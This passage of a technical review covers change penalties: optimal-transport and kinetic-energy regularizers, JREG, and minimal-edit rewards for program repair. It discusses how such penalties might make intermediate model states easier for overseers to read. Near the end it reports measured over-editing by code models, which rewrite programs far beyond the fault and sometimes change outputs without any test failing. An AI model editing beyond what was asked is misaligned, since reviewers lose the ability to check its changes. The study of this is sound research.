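Gradient descent can't enforce the constraint directly, so they put a multiplier $\mu$ on the task loss and raise it for as long as the task remains unsolved. The network trains for a few batches on $L_{\text{task}} + C/\mu$, and then the multiplier changes to

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + a\,L_{\text{task}},$$

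where $a$ is a fixed step size. The penalty weight is thus $\lambda = 1/\mu$. On MNIST, $\mu$ started at 5 and $a$ was 1, with an update every five batches. An untrained classifier that guesses among ten digits has a loss of about 2.3. If the loss is still 2.3 at the first update, $\mu$ rises to 7.3 and the penalty weight falls from 0.2 to about 0.14. Once the loss is down to 0.01, $\mu$ hardly moves.

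The penalty weight can only fall under this schedule, because the task loss is never negative. The pressure to keep updates small is therefore strongest early in training, before the network has converged on a solution. If the weight is too high for the task, the loss stays large and the schedule lowers the weight until the network can learn. This reduces the risk that the network fails at the task because it leaves its input unchanged.

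### What the theorem guarantees

Karkar and colleagues prove that the constrained problem has a solution and that any solution is an optimal transport map between the encoded data and the network's own final states. Suppose a network solves the task and produces the output distribution $\beta$. Any other map that produces the same $\beta$ also solves the task, so the solution that moves the data least must be the optimal transport map to $\beta$. By Benamou and Brenier's result, the same holds whether one measures total displacement or the kinetic energy of a flow. The proof of existence also needs technical assumptions, including that the possible classifiers form a compact set, which rules out classifiers with arbitrarily large weights.

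The substitution works when the loss depends only on the output distribution, as in image generation. A classification loss also depends on where each point is mapped, and a map that preserves the overall distribution can still swap points of different classes.

The two-circle task that Karkar and colleagues use as an illustration is a case where this matters. One class lies on an inner circle and the other on an outer circle around the same centre, and a linear classifier must separate them after transport. Let $w$ be the direction in which the score for the outer class rises. Take the points $x$ on the outer circle and $y$ on the inner circle that lie farthest in the opposite direction. Then $x-y$ points along $-w$. Correct classification requires $T(x)$ to lie farther along $w$ than $T(y)$, so

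$$\langle T(x)-T(y),\; x-y\rangle < 0 .$$

An optimal transport map never makes this product negative (see the previous section), so no map that solves the two-circle task can be an optimal transport map for the data as a whole.

The argument does hold for each class separately. Replacing the map on one class with the optimal transport map to that class's final states keeps every label correct and cannot increase the movement. So for classification, the solution with the least movement is an optimal transport map within each class, but the theorem doesn't restrict how the classes move relative to one another.

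The solution also need not be unique. Brenier's theorem gives a single best map when the target distribution is fixed, but here any final arrangement that the classifier can separate will do. If the classifier for the two circles is free to rotate, we can take any solution with the smallest penalty, rotate its movements and the classifier together about the centre, and get another solution with the same penalty. Two networks could therefore both reach the minimum with quite different intermediate states, so an overseer who has learned to read one might have to start again with the other.

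Optimal transport maps are fairly regular, and the solution inherits this within each class. If the densities of the data and of the final states are bounded above and below on bounded regions, then apart from an exceptional set of measure zero,

$$\|T(x)-T(y)\| \le M\|x-y\|^{\gamma}$$

for some constant $M$ and some exponent $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $M=1$ and $\gamma=1/2$, two inputs 0.01 apart end at most 0.1 apart. If the trained network differs from the ideal map by at most $\varepsilon$, the bound grows by $2\varepsilon$. This kind of stability would be useful against adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to fool a network. But the theorem doesn't supply values for $M$ and $\gamma$, and Karkar and colleagues did not measure $\varepsilon$ in their networks, so there is no number an overseer could rely on.

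### Accuracy with and without the penalty

Karkar and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 points from the two circles, using 800 for training. A well-initialized network of nine blocks classified every test point correctly. When they drew the initial weights from a much wider distribution, accuracy fell to 98 percent on average over 100 runs, and the points moved chaotically from block to block. Adding the penalty raised accuracy to 99.7 percent and made the movement visibly less chaotic.

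The penalty rescued the badly initialized network only in combination with batch normalization, which rescales activations inside each block. The 99.7 percent accuracy came from a fixed penalty weight, while the multiplier schedule gave 99.4 percent. Without batch normalization, the same network reached 90.2 percent without the penalty, 89.7 percent with a fixed weight and 79.1 percent with the schedule. With 100 blocks and no batch normalization, the penalty lowered accuracy from 89.1 percent to 75.7 percent with the schedule and 69.7 percent with a fixed weight. So a change penalty can't be relied on to stabilize a badly behaved network by itself.

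The image experiments compared ordinary training with the multiplier schedule for training sets of different sizes. ResNeXt is a larger residual network in which each block adds up several parallel branches.

| Network and data | Training images | Accuracy without penalty (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-block ResNet, MNIST | 100 | 56.4 | 70.0 |
| | 200 | 74.9 | 82.0 |
| | 500 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
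| | all | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Nine-block ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 26.98 | 25.34 |
| | 1,000 | 49.22 | 51.14 |
| | 5,000 | 70.32 | 72.58 |
| | 50,000 | 91.49 | 91.94 |
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-100 | 12,500 | 45.90 | 48.23 |
| | 25,000 | 62.55 | 64.11 |
| | 50,000 | 72.97 | 76.11 |

The gain is usually largest when data are scarce. This is clearest on MNIST, where the gain is almost 14 points with 100 images and disappears by 500. On CIFAR-10, the gain also grows as the training set shrinks to a few thousand images, but with only 100 the penalty makes results worse. The main exception is ResNeXt, which gains most when trained on the full dataset. Karkar and colleagues think the penalty corrects overfitting in this larger network, which, without the penalty, scored barely higher than the nine-block ResNet. The theory also doesn't cover the ResNeXt result, because the state changes size between some blocks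 and the encoder is trained with the rest of the network.

Except for the MNIST results on all images, the figures are averages of the highest test accuracy each network reached during training, which inflates both columns. The results also depend on the schedule for the penalty weight. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, a fixed weight gave 91.36 percent, slightly below ordinary training.

These results bear indirectly on the hope that a change penalty restricts the strategies training can find. A large network can fit 100 images in many different ways, and a difference of 14 points on new images suggests that the penalty changed which of them training found. But nobody inspected the networks to see whether their procedures differed, and the better generalization could also come from the same procedure carried out with less noise.

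One experiment by Karkar and colleagues bears on readability. Their MNIST classifier used the fixed encoder of a pretrained autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, so they could turn the state after each block back into a picture. The pictures changed much less from block to block with the penalty than without it, at nearly the same accuracy (99.3 against 99.4 percent).

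A person can recognize these states as digits, but could already recognize the digit in the input. The person needs to know how the network decides which digit it is. If the last picture still looks like the first, the evidence for the decision must lie in differences that are hard to see in the pictures, or in the classifier, which has two layers of its own that aren't penalized. The experiment shows that the penalty preserves the input's appearance, which is easier than making the decision readable.

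### Training one block at a time

End-to-end training sends gradients back through every block, so it has to store the activations of all of them. Module-wise training saves memory by splitting the network into modules of one or more blocks. Each module has its own small classifier and loss, and no gradients pass between modules.

The drawback is that early modules learn too greedily. An early module trained to classify as well as it can by itself may discard information that later modules need, and accuracy then stops rising with depth or even falls. Karkar, Ayed and colleagues (2022), in *Block-wise Training of Residual Networks via the Minimizing Movement Scheme*, addressed this by penalizing each module for moving its input. Module $T_k$ and its classifier $F_k$ minimize

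$$L(F_k, T_k(x)) + \lambda\,\|T_k(x)-x\|^2,$$

where $x$ is the state the module receives. With a strong enough penalty, a module hardly moves the points and so at least preserves what the previous module achieved. When a module contains several blocks, the penalty is the sum of their squared updates, which worked better in practice than the net displacement.

The objective has the same form as a round of the JKO scheme, with the loss of the best available classifier in place of the distance to a target distribution. Procedures of this kind are called minimizing movement schemes. Under strong convexity conditions, the scheme converges to the lowest loss as the steps become small and numerous. Classification losses usually don't meet these conditions, so the theory gives a reason to expect the modules to build on one another but doesn't prove that they will.

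For a ten-block network trained one block after another on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the penalty raised accuracy from 45.67 to 51.34 percent, about the same as the 50.63 percent from end-to-end training. Without the penalty, accuracy dropped sharply after the first block. On the full dataset, the penalty raised accuracy only from 88.02 to 88.20 percent, below the 91.88 percent from end-to-end training.

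*Module-wise Training of Neural Networks via the Minimizing Movement Scheme* (Karkar, Ayed and colleagues, 2023) reports larger gains. It mostly trains the modules in parallel, passing each batch through the whole network and updating each module from its own loss.

| Network and data | Modules | No penalty (%) | Penalty (%) | End-to-end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, STL10 | 2 | 79.85 | 80.04 | 77.73 |
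| ResNet-110, STL10 | 16 | 73.57 | 77.22 | 77.73 |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 4 | 58.43 | 60.30 | 58.10 |
| Swin transformer, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 69.34 | 74.11 | 75.03 |

The method used 10 to 60 percent less memory than end-to-end training in most of these comparisons, though splitting a network into only two modules sometimes saved almost none. The end-to-end figures come from other papers, so the comparison with the no-penalty column is more reliable. The penalty sometimes produced minimal gains when the modules were trained one after another.

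The penalty weight $\lambda$ differs greatly between experiments. It was one millionth for the first two modules on TinyImageNet, and 1 for the first half of the 16-module network on STL10. Because the states also differ in size and scale, $\lambda$ alone doesn't measure how strongly the penalty constrained a network.

Module-wise training gives each module its own classifier, so an overseer can read a prediction after every module. These predictions do not depend on the penalty, which can make the early ones less accurate. In the 16-module network on STL10, the penalty lowered the accuracy of the early modules and raised that of only the later ones. The penalty spreads classification over more of the network, so an overseer would see the predictions improve more gradually but would have to wait longer for a reliable one.

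### Later uses of the penalty

Since 2025, researchers have adapted these ideas to other networks and purposes. *Dynamical Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) adds the kinetic-energy penalty to a network that stores a signal, such as an image, as a function from coordinates to values. The penalty is essentially the one from 2020 multiplied by the step size. The paper reports better convergence and better preservation of fine detail.

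Qi (2025), in *Optimal Depth of Neural Networks*, penalizes updates more heavily the deeper they occur, so that a network can stop early when further blocks would add little. With this penalty, a ResNet-50's updates shrank steadily with depth, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 69.8 to 72.2 percent. These results are weak evidence for the penalty. The new training also added a classification loss at intermediate layers, which could account for the gain in accuracy. Qi also acknowledges that the baseline was low, and describes the results in a note as coming from a "final corrected simulation".

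Karkar and colleagues found the reverse of Qi's weighting best in most of their module-wise experiments, where they halved the penalty for the second half of the network. Qi penalizes the late blocks more heavily to push the computation into the early ones, which suits early stopping. Karkar and colleagues penalize the first modules more heavily to keep them from using up information too soon. The weighting would determine where in the network most of the change takes place, and so where an overseer would look.

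*DiffusionBlocks* (2025) trains the blocks of a network without a change penalty. Each block learns to recover the target from a noisy version of it, with noise levels in a range assigned to that block. The blocks can train independently, and a network split into $B$ blocks needs only $1/B$ of the training memory. As in the JKO scheme, an overseer knows each block's task in advance. If knowing these tasks is what makes intermediate states understandable, assigning them directly might work better than a change penalty.

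*Nonlocal Mean-Field Control and Layer-Decoupled Training for Transformers* (Wang, Gao and Lai, 2026), the most recent extension, applies the kinetic-energy penalty to residual networks of self-attention layers, in which every token's update depends on all the other tokens. During training, each layer has its own set of velocities for the tokens. One term penalizes the size of these velocities, and another penalizes their mismatch with what the attention layer would produce. After a forward and a backward pass, all the layers can update in parallel.

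The evidence for the penalty consists of plots from two small tasks, in which a cloud of random points has to form two half-moons or a checkerboard. Wang and colleagues report that the penalty makes the paths smoother but the points match the target somewhat less closely. They also compared their training algorithm with Adam, a standard optimizer. On a target of eight clusters, the best networks trained with their algorithm had a matching error of 0.0153, against 0.0197 with Adam. Both methods included the kinetic-energy penalty, so the difference comes from the training algorithm. These attention networks lack the normalization and feed-forward layers of a full transformer, and both can change how a penalty on the updates works.

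## Change penalties in transformers

In a transformer, the state is a list of vectors, one for each token. Each block updates it twice: an attention layer moves information between tokens, then a feed-forward layer processes each token separately. Most language models also normalize the state before a layer reads it, so the layer responds mainly to each vector's direction and hardly to its length. So there are two natural ways to penalize change. OT-Transformer penalizes the squared length of the updates, as the methods for flows and residual networks do. A regularizer called JREG penalizes only how far the updates turn the state.

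### OT-Transformer

In an ordinary transformer, the text passes through the stack of blocks once. Kan, Li and Osher (2025), in *OT-Transformer*, treat the whole stack as a velocity instead. The stack $f$ computes a velocity from the current state, the state moves a short way in that direction, and the same stack computes the next velocity from the new state. With $M$ steps that together last a time $T$, each step has length $\Delta t = T/M$ and

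$$X_{m+1} = X_m + \Delta t \, f(X_m).$$

This makes it a looped model, a network that applies the same block (here a whole stack) repeatedly to its own state. For each example, training minimizes

$$G(X_M, y) + \frac{\lambda\,\Delta t}{2} \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} \|f(X_m)\|^2 ,$$

where $G$ is the task loss, including the output layer, and $y$ is the correct output. The second term is the kinetic energy multiplied by $\lambda/2$.

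The penalty measures only part of the computation. The version of GPT-2 used here, a language model from 2019, has 12 blocks. With ten steps, the state passes through 120 blocks, but the penalty counts only ten updates. Between updates, the 12 blocks can move the state any distance, provided that the output of the stack is small. The repetition also makes the chain of opaque steps through the blocks about ten times as long, which makes oversight harder, and the penalty does nothing to offset this.

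Every block has its own skip connection, so $f(X)$ as written in the equation already contains a copy of $X$, and the velocity is small only if the blocks cancel most of the state they received. Penalizing $f$ therefore differs from penalizing the updates of the individual blocks. Kan and colleagues describe the model with a single step of length 1 as identical to the original transformer, but the equation, taken literally, gives $X_0 + f(X_0)$, while the original computes $f(X_0)$.

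### Uniqueness and stability

*Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures*, a later paper on the same model, proves that the training problem has a unique solution if and only if $\lambda$ is positive. The theorem concerns an idealized problem in which training can choose any velocity field. As with flows, the task loss alone does not determine the path.

The paper's proof uses a differential equation from control theory, but a simpler argument gives the idea. Hold the output layer fixed. The cheapest path to any endpoint $Z$ is a straight line at constant speed, so choosing the best path reduces to choosing the endpoint that minimizes

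$$G(Z,y) + \frac{\lambda}{2T}\,\|Z - X_0\|^2 .$$

For a linear output layer with the usual losses, the first term is convex. The second is strictly convex whenever $\lambda > 0$, so the sum has exactly one minimum. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Z = X_0 - \frac{T}{\lambda}\,\nabla G(Z,y).$$

The ideal computation is one step against the gradient of the loss, which gets shorter as the penalty weight grows. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the later blocks of ordinary residual networks tend to move their input in this direction.

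However, the ideal velocity in this formula depends on the correct answer $y$, which a real network has to infer from the text. So the theorem describes the best path for an example whose answer is known, but does not explain how the network finds that path, which is mostly what an overseer would want to read.

Uniqueness also holds only in a narrow sense. A real model learns its input embedding and output layer too, so a rotation gives different states with the same loss and penalty, as in the two-circle task. Different weights can also produce the same velocity field.

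The paper's main result is a stability bound. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which the output layer can stretch a vector. If $\lambda > TL^2$, the outputs $\tilde y_1$ and $\tilde y_2$ for two embedded inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ with targets $y_1$ and $y_2$ satisfy

$$\|\tilde y_1 - \tilde y_2\| \le \left(1 - \frac{TL^2}{\lambda}\right)^{-1}\left(L\,\|X_1 - X_2\| + \frac{TL^2}{\lambda}\,\|y_1 - y_2\|\right).$$

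Suppose $T = L = 1$ and two inputs with the same target differ by 0.01. With $\lambda = 2$ the outputs differ by at most 0.02, and with $\lambda = 1.1$ by at most 0.11. As $\lambda$ grows, the bound tightens toward 0.01, the value the output layer alone would give if the blocks left the state unchanged.

The trained models probably did not meet the condition. In both image experiments $T$ was 1 and $\lambda$ was 0.01, so $L$ would have to be below 0.1. Kan and colleagues divide the penalty by the number of entries in the state. The later paper's formula omits this division, but the two papers report the same accuracies on the tasks they share. If the runs did use the division, the theorem's weight for MNIST is about a thousand times smaller, and $L$ would have to be below roughly 0.003. The theorem is probably better read as a reason to expect a stabilizing effect than as a guarantee about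 these models.

### How much of the gain comes from the penalty

*Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures* reports three experiments on text. Two use Shakespeare's works, and the third uses OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 9 billion training tokens. The table gives the lowest test loss, then the test loss at the end of training. NanoGPT is a small open implementation of the GPT architecture.

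| Model and data | Ordinary transformer, best / final | OT-Transformer, best / final |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT, Shakespeare by character | 1.47 / 2.68 | 1.44 / 1.44 |
| GPT-2, Shakespeare by word | 4.91 / 5.18 | 4.87 / 4.96 |
| GPT-2, OpenWebText | 3.20 / 3.21 | 3.02 / 3.03 |

The paper highlights the drop in loss from 2.68 to 1.44 as a 46 percent reduction with 42 percent fewer parameters. The size of the drop mostly reflects when training stopped. The ordinary nanoGPT's loss had reached 1.47 before climbing as the model overfitted, so stopping at the right moment would have produced a model only 2 percent worse than OT-Transformer. OT-Transformer's smaller size and resistance to overfitting are still real advantages.

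Overfitting doesn't explain the OpenWebText result, because the best and final losses there are nearly equal. A drop in loss from 3.21 to 3.03 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 21 equally likely tokens instead of 25. Both models have 123.7 million parameters, but OT-Transformer runs its blocks ten times per prediction, so it uses far more computation. The paper reports one run of each model.

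Separating the effect of the penalty from that of the repetition requires a repeated model without the penalty. The two papers include one only for images and for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a film review is positive. The figures here are test accuracies in percent, again best and final.

| Task | Ordinary | Repeated, no penalty | Repeated, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 93.0 / 93.0 | 96.8 / 96.8 | 97.1 / 97.1 |
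| Cats and dogs | 79.3 / 77.6 | 78.8 / 78.2 | 79.5 / 79.0 |
| Film reviews | 83.9 / 83.7 | 82.7 / 82.1 | 84.6 / 83.7 |

On MNIST, repetition accounts for 3.8 of the 4.1 points gained. On cats and dogs, the penalty adds 0.7 or 0.8 points, less than half of the 1.7 points the ordinary model loses between its best and final states. The penalty helps most on film reviews, where repetition alone makes the model worse, but even there the penalized model only matches the ordinary one at the end of training.

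The film-review figures in the middle column come from models with a very weak penalty, because every run without a penalty failed when its gradients grew without limit. The same happened in a task of recognizing objects from clouds of 3D points, where a weak penalty wasn't enough to prevent it. With a sufficient penalty, all runs finished and accuracy was 89.9 percent, compared with 87.4 percent for the ordinary model. Preventing these failures is the clearest benefit of the penalty in either paper, though the repetition introduced the problem.

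There is no unpenalized repeated model for text, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.18 gain on OpenWebText comes from the penalty. If the results on text are like those on MNIST, the penalty contributes very little of the gain.

The papers also test an older design, the N-ODE Transformer, which repeats each block separately before passing the state to the next. Adding the penalty did not change its final accuracy on cats and dogs, and raised its best accuracy on film reviews by only 0.3 points. Kan and colleagues suggest that the velocity changes abruptly from one block to the next, which works against a penalty that favours constant velocity. An ordinary language model also has different weights in every block, so the N-ODE result may be the better guide to how a kinetic-energy penalty would affect such a model.

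### The jump-suppressing regularizer

JREG leaves the architecture alone and adds a penalty to ordinary pretraining. Shibata and colleagues measure the displacement of a layer by the angle between the state $h_{\ell-1}$ it receives and the state $h_\ell$ it produces:

$$\Psi_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(h_{\ell-1}, h_\ell)\big).$$

The displacement is 0 if the direction stays the same, 0.5 if it turns by a right angle and 1 if it reverses. In many open-weight models, the direction turns sharply at the last layer. This turn is the jump in the method's name, and it grows during training. In Pythia 1B, an open model with published checkpoints, the last layer's displacement was 0.010 higher than the previous layer's a fifth of the way through training and 0.112 higher at the end. The size of the jump depends on the number of updates as well as the amount of text. Of two 170-million-parameter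 models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the one trained for 20,000 updates had a jump of 0.019 and the one trained for 200,000 had a jump of 0.072.

Shibata and colleagues suspected that such models leave too much work to the last layer and underuse the middle ones. Their objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \Psi_\ell, \qquad w_\ell = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha k}} .$$

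The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the penalty concentrates on late layers. In the main setting, where $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are both 1, the last layer gets 63 percent of the weight, the one before it 23 percent and the one before that 9 percent. The other 27 layers of the largest model share the remaining 5 percent. Qi also wrote down a transformer version of the depth-weighted update penalty, but tested the idea only on an image classifier.

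The weights extend beyond the last layer because when Shibata and colleagues penalized that layer alone, its displacement fell but the jump moved to the layer before it. An overseer who hoped to use such a penalty to make one layer easier to follow would also have to check the neighbouring layers.

They pretrained models of three sizes with and without JREG. Accuracy is the average over nine standard tests of language understanding.

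| Parameters | Last-layer displacement, without / with JREG | Average accuracy (%), without / with JREG |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.1322 / 0.0067 | 47.5 / 48.5 |
| 1 billion | 0.0906 / 0.0039 | 55.8 / 56.2 |
| 3.4 billion | 0.0758 / 0.0018 | 60.2 / 60.8 |

In the largest model, the last layer's displacement fell from the equivalent of a 32-degree turn to that of a 5-degree turn, while most of the first 26 layers turned the state slightly more than before. The penalty mainly moved the change to earlier layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the total displacement across all 16 layers fell by only 8 percent, though the last layer's share nearly vanished.

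A less prominent result, with $\alpha = 0$, is more relevant to change penalties in general. This setting weights every layer equally, so the penalty applies to the total displacement. In the 170-million-parameter model, it reduced the summed displacement from 1.05 to 0.25, and average accuracy was 48.3 percent, compared with 47.5 percent without the penalty. So a small language model can do these tasks just as well while turning its state far less. This doesn't show that the model computes less, since a network can also reduce the angles by making its states longer.

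The accuracy gains are small and noisy. Shibata and colleagues repeated the 170-million-parameter comparison with ten random seeds and found a mean gain of 0.41 points, statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The table's gain of a full point comes from one of the more favourable seeds, and the ordinary model did better with three of the ten. More than half of the mean gain comes from a single test of yes-or-no questions, and the ordinary model's score on that test ranged from 51.1 to 61.4 percent across seeds. At 3.4 billion parameters, JREG lowered the scores on three of the nine tests.

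The evidence is stronger after instruction fine-tuning. With GPT-4 as judge, the 3.4-billion-parameter JREG model scored higher on all three benchmarks, and the average gain of 0.46 was stable across five fine-tuning seeds. The jump was also still absent after fine-tuning. But all five comparisons presumably start from the same two pretrained models, so they don't show how much the results would differ with another pair.

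Penalizing displacement did not make language models of up to 3.4 billion parameters clearly worse, and training took no longer, although memory use rose by 36 percent for the largest model. These results matter for oversight mainly because they remove an objection. Few developers would consider a penalty that made their models clearly worse, however readable the states became.

### Unpenalized Pythia models and optimal transport

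A change penalty is most useful where ordinary training leaves unnecessary movement. Quemy (2026), in *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth*, looked for such movement in two Pythia models, with 12 and 24 layers, trained without a change penalty.

For the main measurement, Quemy averaged each distinct token's state over all its occurrences in a text collection, giving a cloud of points at every layer, one per token. The network pairs each point in one layer's cloud with the same token's point in the next. Quemy computed the pairing between the two clouds that requires the least total movement, then tested whether the network's pairing requires more and whether it sends each token where the least-movement pairing would.

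Exact pairings are hard to compute for large clouds in many dimensions, so Quemy projected the states to 16 dimensions and drew 4,000 tokens from each cloud. Two independent samples differ even when the layer does nothing. Quemy estimated this sampling error from two samples of the same layer, subtracted it, and drew no conclusion about a cost when the error exceeded 30 percent of it. He also removed the cloud's average movement before comparing individual tokens, because shifting every token by the same vector is always optimal.

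A rank correlation between the actual and optimal moves measures how well their directions agree. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.41 at the first layer and 0.89 at the last in the 12-layer model, and 0.50 and 0.88 in the 24-layer model. So at the last layer, most tokens move roughly as they would under optimal transport.

In the smaller model, the first layer's transport cost was within 6 percent of the optimum although the agreement was poor. This is possible because different pairings can have nearly the same transport cost. For example, suppose points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) must end at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both pairings have a transport cost of 2 per point, but each point moves at right angles to the direction it would take under the other pairing. An overseer who wants to follow the computation therefore can't rely on a low transport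 cost to identify which token went where.

By contrast, the directions agreed well at the last layer of the smaller model, but the token-specific moves incurred a penalty 14 to 27 percent higher than necessary. The larger model showed no such excess.

In a separate measurement on checkpoints of the smaller model, training raised agreement at the last layer from 0.64 to 0.86 and lowered it at the first layer from 0.52 to 0.37. Before training, a linear map explains 97 percent of the last layer's movement, and Quemy attributes the 0.64 agreement to this. After training, most of the movement is nonlinear but still follows the optimal map. In the 24-layer model, however, a linear map explains 90 percent of the last layer's movement, so the two models may reach similar scores in different ways.

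Little is known about the middle layers, because only four of 12 transitions in the smaller model and five of 24 in the larger one moved individual tokens far enough for the cost to be measurable. At one middle transition, the sampling error was almost three times the cost itself. Groups of layers are easier to measure because their movements accumulate, and a block of six layers in the smaller model and one of 16 in the larger both came out close to optimal. But measuring a block compares only its first and last clouds, so the token-by-token changes inside it could still be roundabout.

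Averaging over contexts also raises the measured agreement. When Quemy used individual occurrences instead of averages, agreement in the smaller model dropped from 0.89 to 0.74 at the last layer and from 0.41 to 0.21 at the first. Averaging removes the context-specific part of how the model interprets a token, and interpreting tokens in context is much of what a language model does.

At the last layer of the smaller model, about 99 percent of the squared movement of these averaged states comes from a shift that is the same for every token. A penalty on squared length would therefore act almost entirely on this shift. Subtracting the average movement before computing the penalty would focus it on the changes that distinguish one token from another, but none of the methods above does this.

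The jump-suppressing penalty can still be useful even if the last layer is efficient. Quemy took the clouds before and after each layer as given, while JREG changes them. A path can also be wasteful overall even if every step is optimal, because a whole cloud can take a detour in which each shift is the most efficient way to reach the next position.

### Bends in the path and predictions from middle layers

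Kinetic-energy penalties favour straight paths, which may be a problem for reasoning. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, measured the average turn between successive updates in three ordinary language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The turns were 41 to 48 degrees for prompts that called for reasoning or analogies, and 15 to 18 degrees for prompts that only varied the wording. The prompts were short, with 30 in each category, and they differed in more than the reasoning they required. Still, if harder problems need paths that bend more, a penalty could hurt reasoning while average accuracy barely changes.

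Only one experiment in this group comes close to testing readability. Shibata and colleagues stopped their models at each middle layer, applied the output layer to the state there, and measured how well it predicted the next token. With JREG, the loss was lower at every middle layer. That is at least partly to be expected when the last layers turn the state less, and an earlier prediction doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Early predictions also don't require a smooth path, since the final jump persists even in LayerSkip, a model trained to predict words from every layer.

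Otherwise the papers on penalties measured loss, accuracy and training stability, while Quemy, as well as Pandey and colleagues, measured the geometry of unpenalized models. Nobody gave the states of a penalized transformer to a person or a monitoring model and asked what the network was doing. The JREG models would suit such a test well because they include ten pairs at 170 million parameters in which both models have the same architecture and training data and nearly the same accuracy. A difference in how well an overseer reads them would therefore be hard to attribute to a difference in the models' ability.

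## Minimal-edit objectives for code and text

When a model revises a program or an essay, its states are drafts, which people can read directly. A minimal-edit objective rewards the model for changing little of the draft it receives. The objective compares only the first draft with the last, so it doesn't limit the computation in between, which may include thousands of words of reasoning for a one-character change.

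Nearly all the research concerns program repair, because a test suite can check automatically whether a repaired program works. Prose has no such check, and the experiments below all use code.

### Measuring an edit

The standard name for the smallest number of edits between two drafts is the Levenshtein distance. The units can be characters, tokens or whole lines. Take a Python function that should count how many scores reach a limit:

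```python
def count_passing(scores, limit):
    total = 0
    for s in scores:
        if s > limit:
            total += 1
    return total
```

Suppose a function that counts passing scores uses `>` where it should use `>=`, because a score equal to the limit should pass. One repair replaces only that token and another replaces the whole body with `return sum(s >= limit for s in scores)`, but both pass the same tests.

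| Measure | One-token repair | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Edited lines | 1 | 5 |
| Edited lines / lines in the original | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Edited tokens in the body | 1 | 16 |
| Edited tokens / tokens in the longer body | 0.06 | 0.89 |

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, use the measure in the second row, the share of lines changed, and call it the edit cost. They acknowledge that changing 1 line of 3 has the same edit cost as changing 10 lines of 30, although the second change takes longer to review.

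The rewrite is shorter than the original, and some programmers would prefer it. But a reviewer of the one-token repair only has to decide whether `>=` is right, while a reviewer of the rewrite also has to check that the new line does everything the old five did.

### Over-editing in current models

Over-editing means changing more than the task requires, so measuring it requires knowing the smallest sufficient change. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) ensured this by breaking working programs themselves. They took 400 Python problems from a public benchmark and put one or two small faults into each reference solution, such as a flipped comparison or an off-by-one index. Undoing the faults gives the minimal patch. Half of these patches change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

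If $C$ is the broken program, $G$ the program after the minimal patch and $M$ the model's version, the excess edit is

$$E(M) = d(M,C) - d(G,C),$$

where $d$ is the token measure in the last row of the table. The one-token repair above has an excess of 0 and the rewrite has an excess of 0.83.

Across 50 model settings, the average excess was 0.195. GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 81 percent of problems with an excess of 0.30, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed on 92 percent with an excess of 0.07. Correct repairs therefore don't require large edits. In one problem with a one-line fault, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, and its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Letting models reason for longer had no consistent effect.

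Zhu and colleagues also had a model classify 530 repairs that passed the tests but had an excess of at least 0.5. The categories overlapped. About 64 percent of the repairs added defensive checks, 63 percent solved the task afresh instead of patching the code, and 35 percent changed the program's outputs or side effects. The last group matters most to an overseer because the program's behaviour changed without any test failing. A large excess doesn't always mean over-editing, though. When a person checked 100 such repairs, about 18 percent of the clear cases were valid alternative fixes.

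The problem is partly how models interpret the request. When Zhu and colleagues told models to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and the pass rate rose from 81.5 to 83.7 percent. But in experiments by Ke and colleagues, asking GPT-4 for minimal changes lowered its pass rate on Verilog, a language for describing hardware, from 69.5 to 56.0 percent, though more of its repairs were as small as the reference patch.

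### A reward for small correct repairs

Ordinary training can make over-editing worse. Ke and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on Verilog repair, rewarding only correctness. Its pass rate rose from 57.4 to 68.4 percent, but the share of attempts that were both correct and no larger than the reference patch fell from 36.7 to 8.5 percent.

Their method, PRepair, adds an edit penalty. An incorrect attempt gets a reward of 0. A correct attempt $i$ with edit cost $D_i$ gets

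$$R_i = 1 - \beta\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{D_i - \bar D}{s}\right),$$

where $\bar D$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the edit cost among the group's correct attempts, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The coefficient $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The penalty applies only if the share of correct attempts in the group reaches a threshold, and otherwise every correct attempt gets 1. The best setting in their tests on Python had a threshold of 0.8 and $\beta = 0.05$.

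Suppose five attempts at the counting function are all correct, four of them one-token repairs and the fifth the rewrite. The mean edit cost is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.27, so the small repairs each get a reward of 0.98 and the rewrite gets 0.96. The training algorithm rescales rewards within each group, so even this small difference affects training, and when every attempt is correct, edit size alone determines which ones are favoured. A correct repair always gets at least 0.95, so no incorrect attempt can outscore it.

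Karkar and colleagues started with a strong penalty and relaxed it, whereas PRepair applies no penalty to a problem until the model can usually solve it.

On Verilog, the model trained with PRepair passed 68.7 percent of the time, and 68.1 percent of its attempts were correct and no larger than the reference patch. On Python, the pass rate was 91.2 percent, compared with 89.8 percent after training for correctness alone, and the share of small correct repairs was 81.6 percent, compared with 47.4 percent. A 3-billion-parameter model passed slightly less often on Python with the penalty than without it, at 79.1 percent compared with 80.5 percent.

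### Fine-tuning that favours copying

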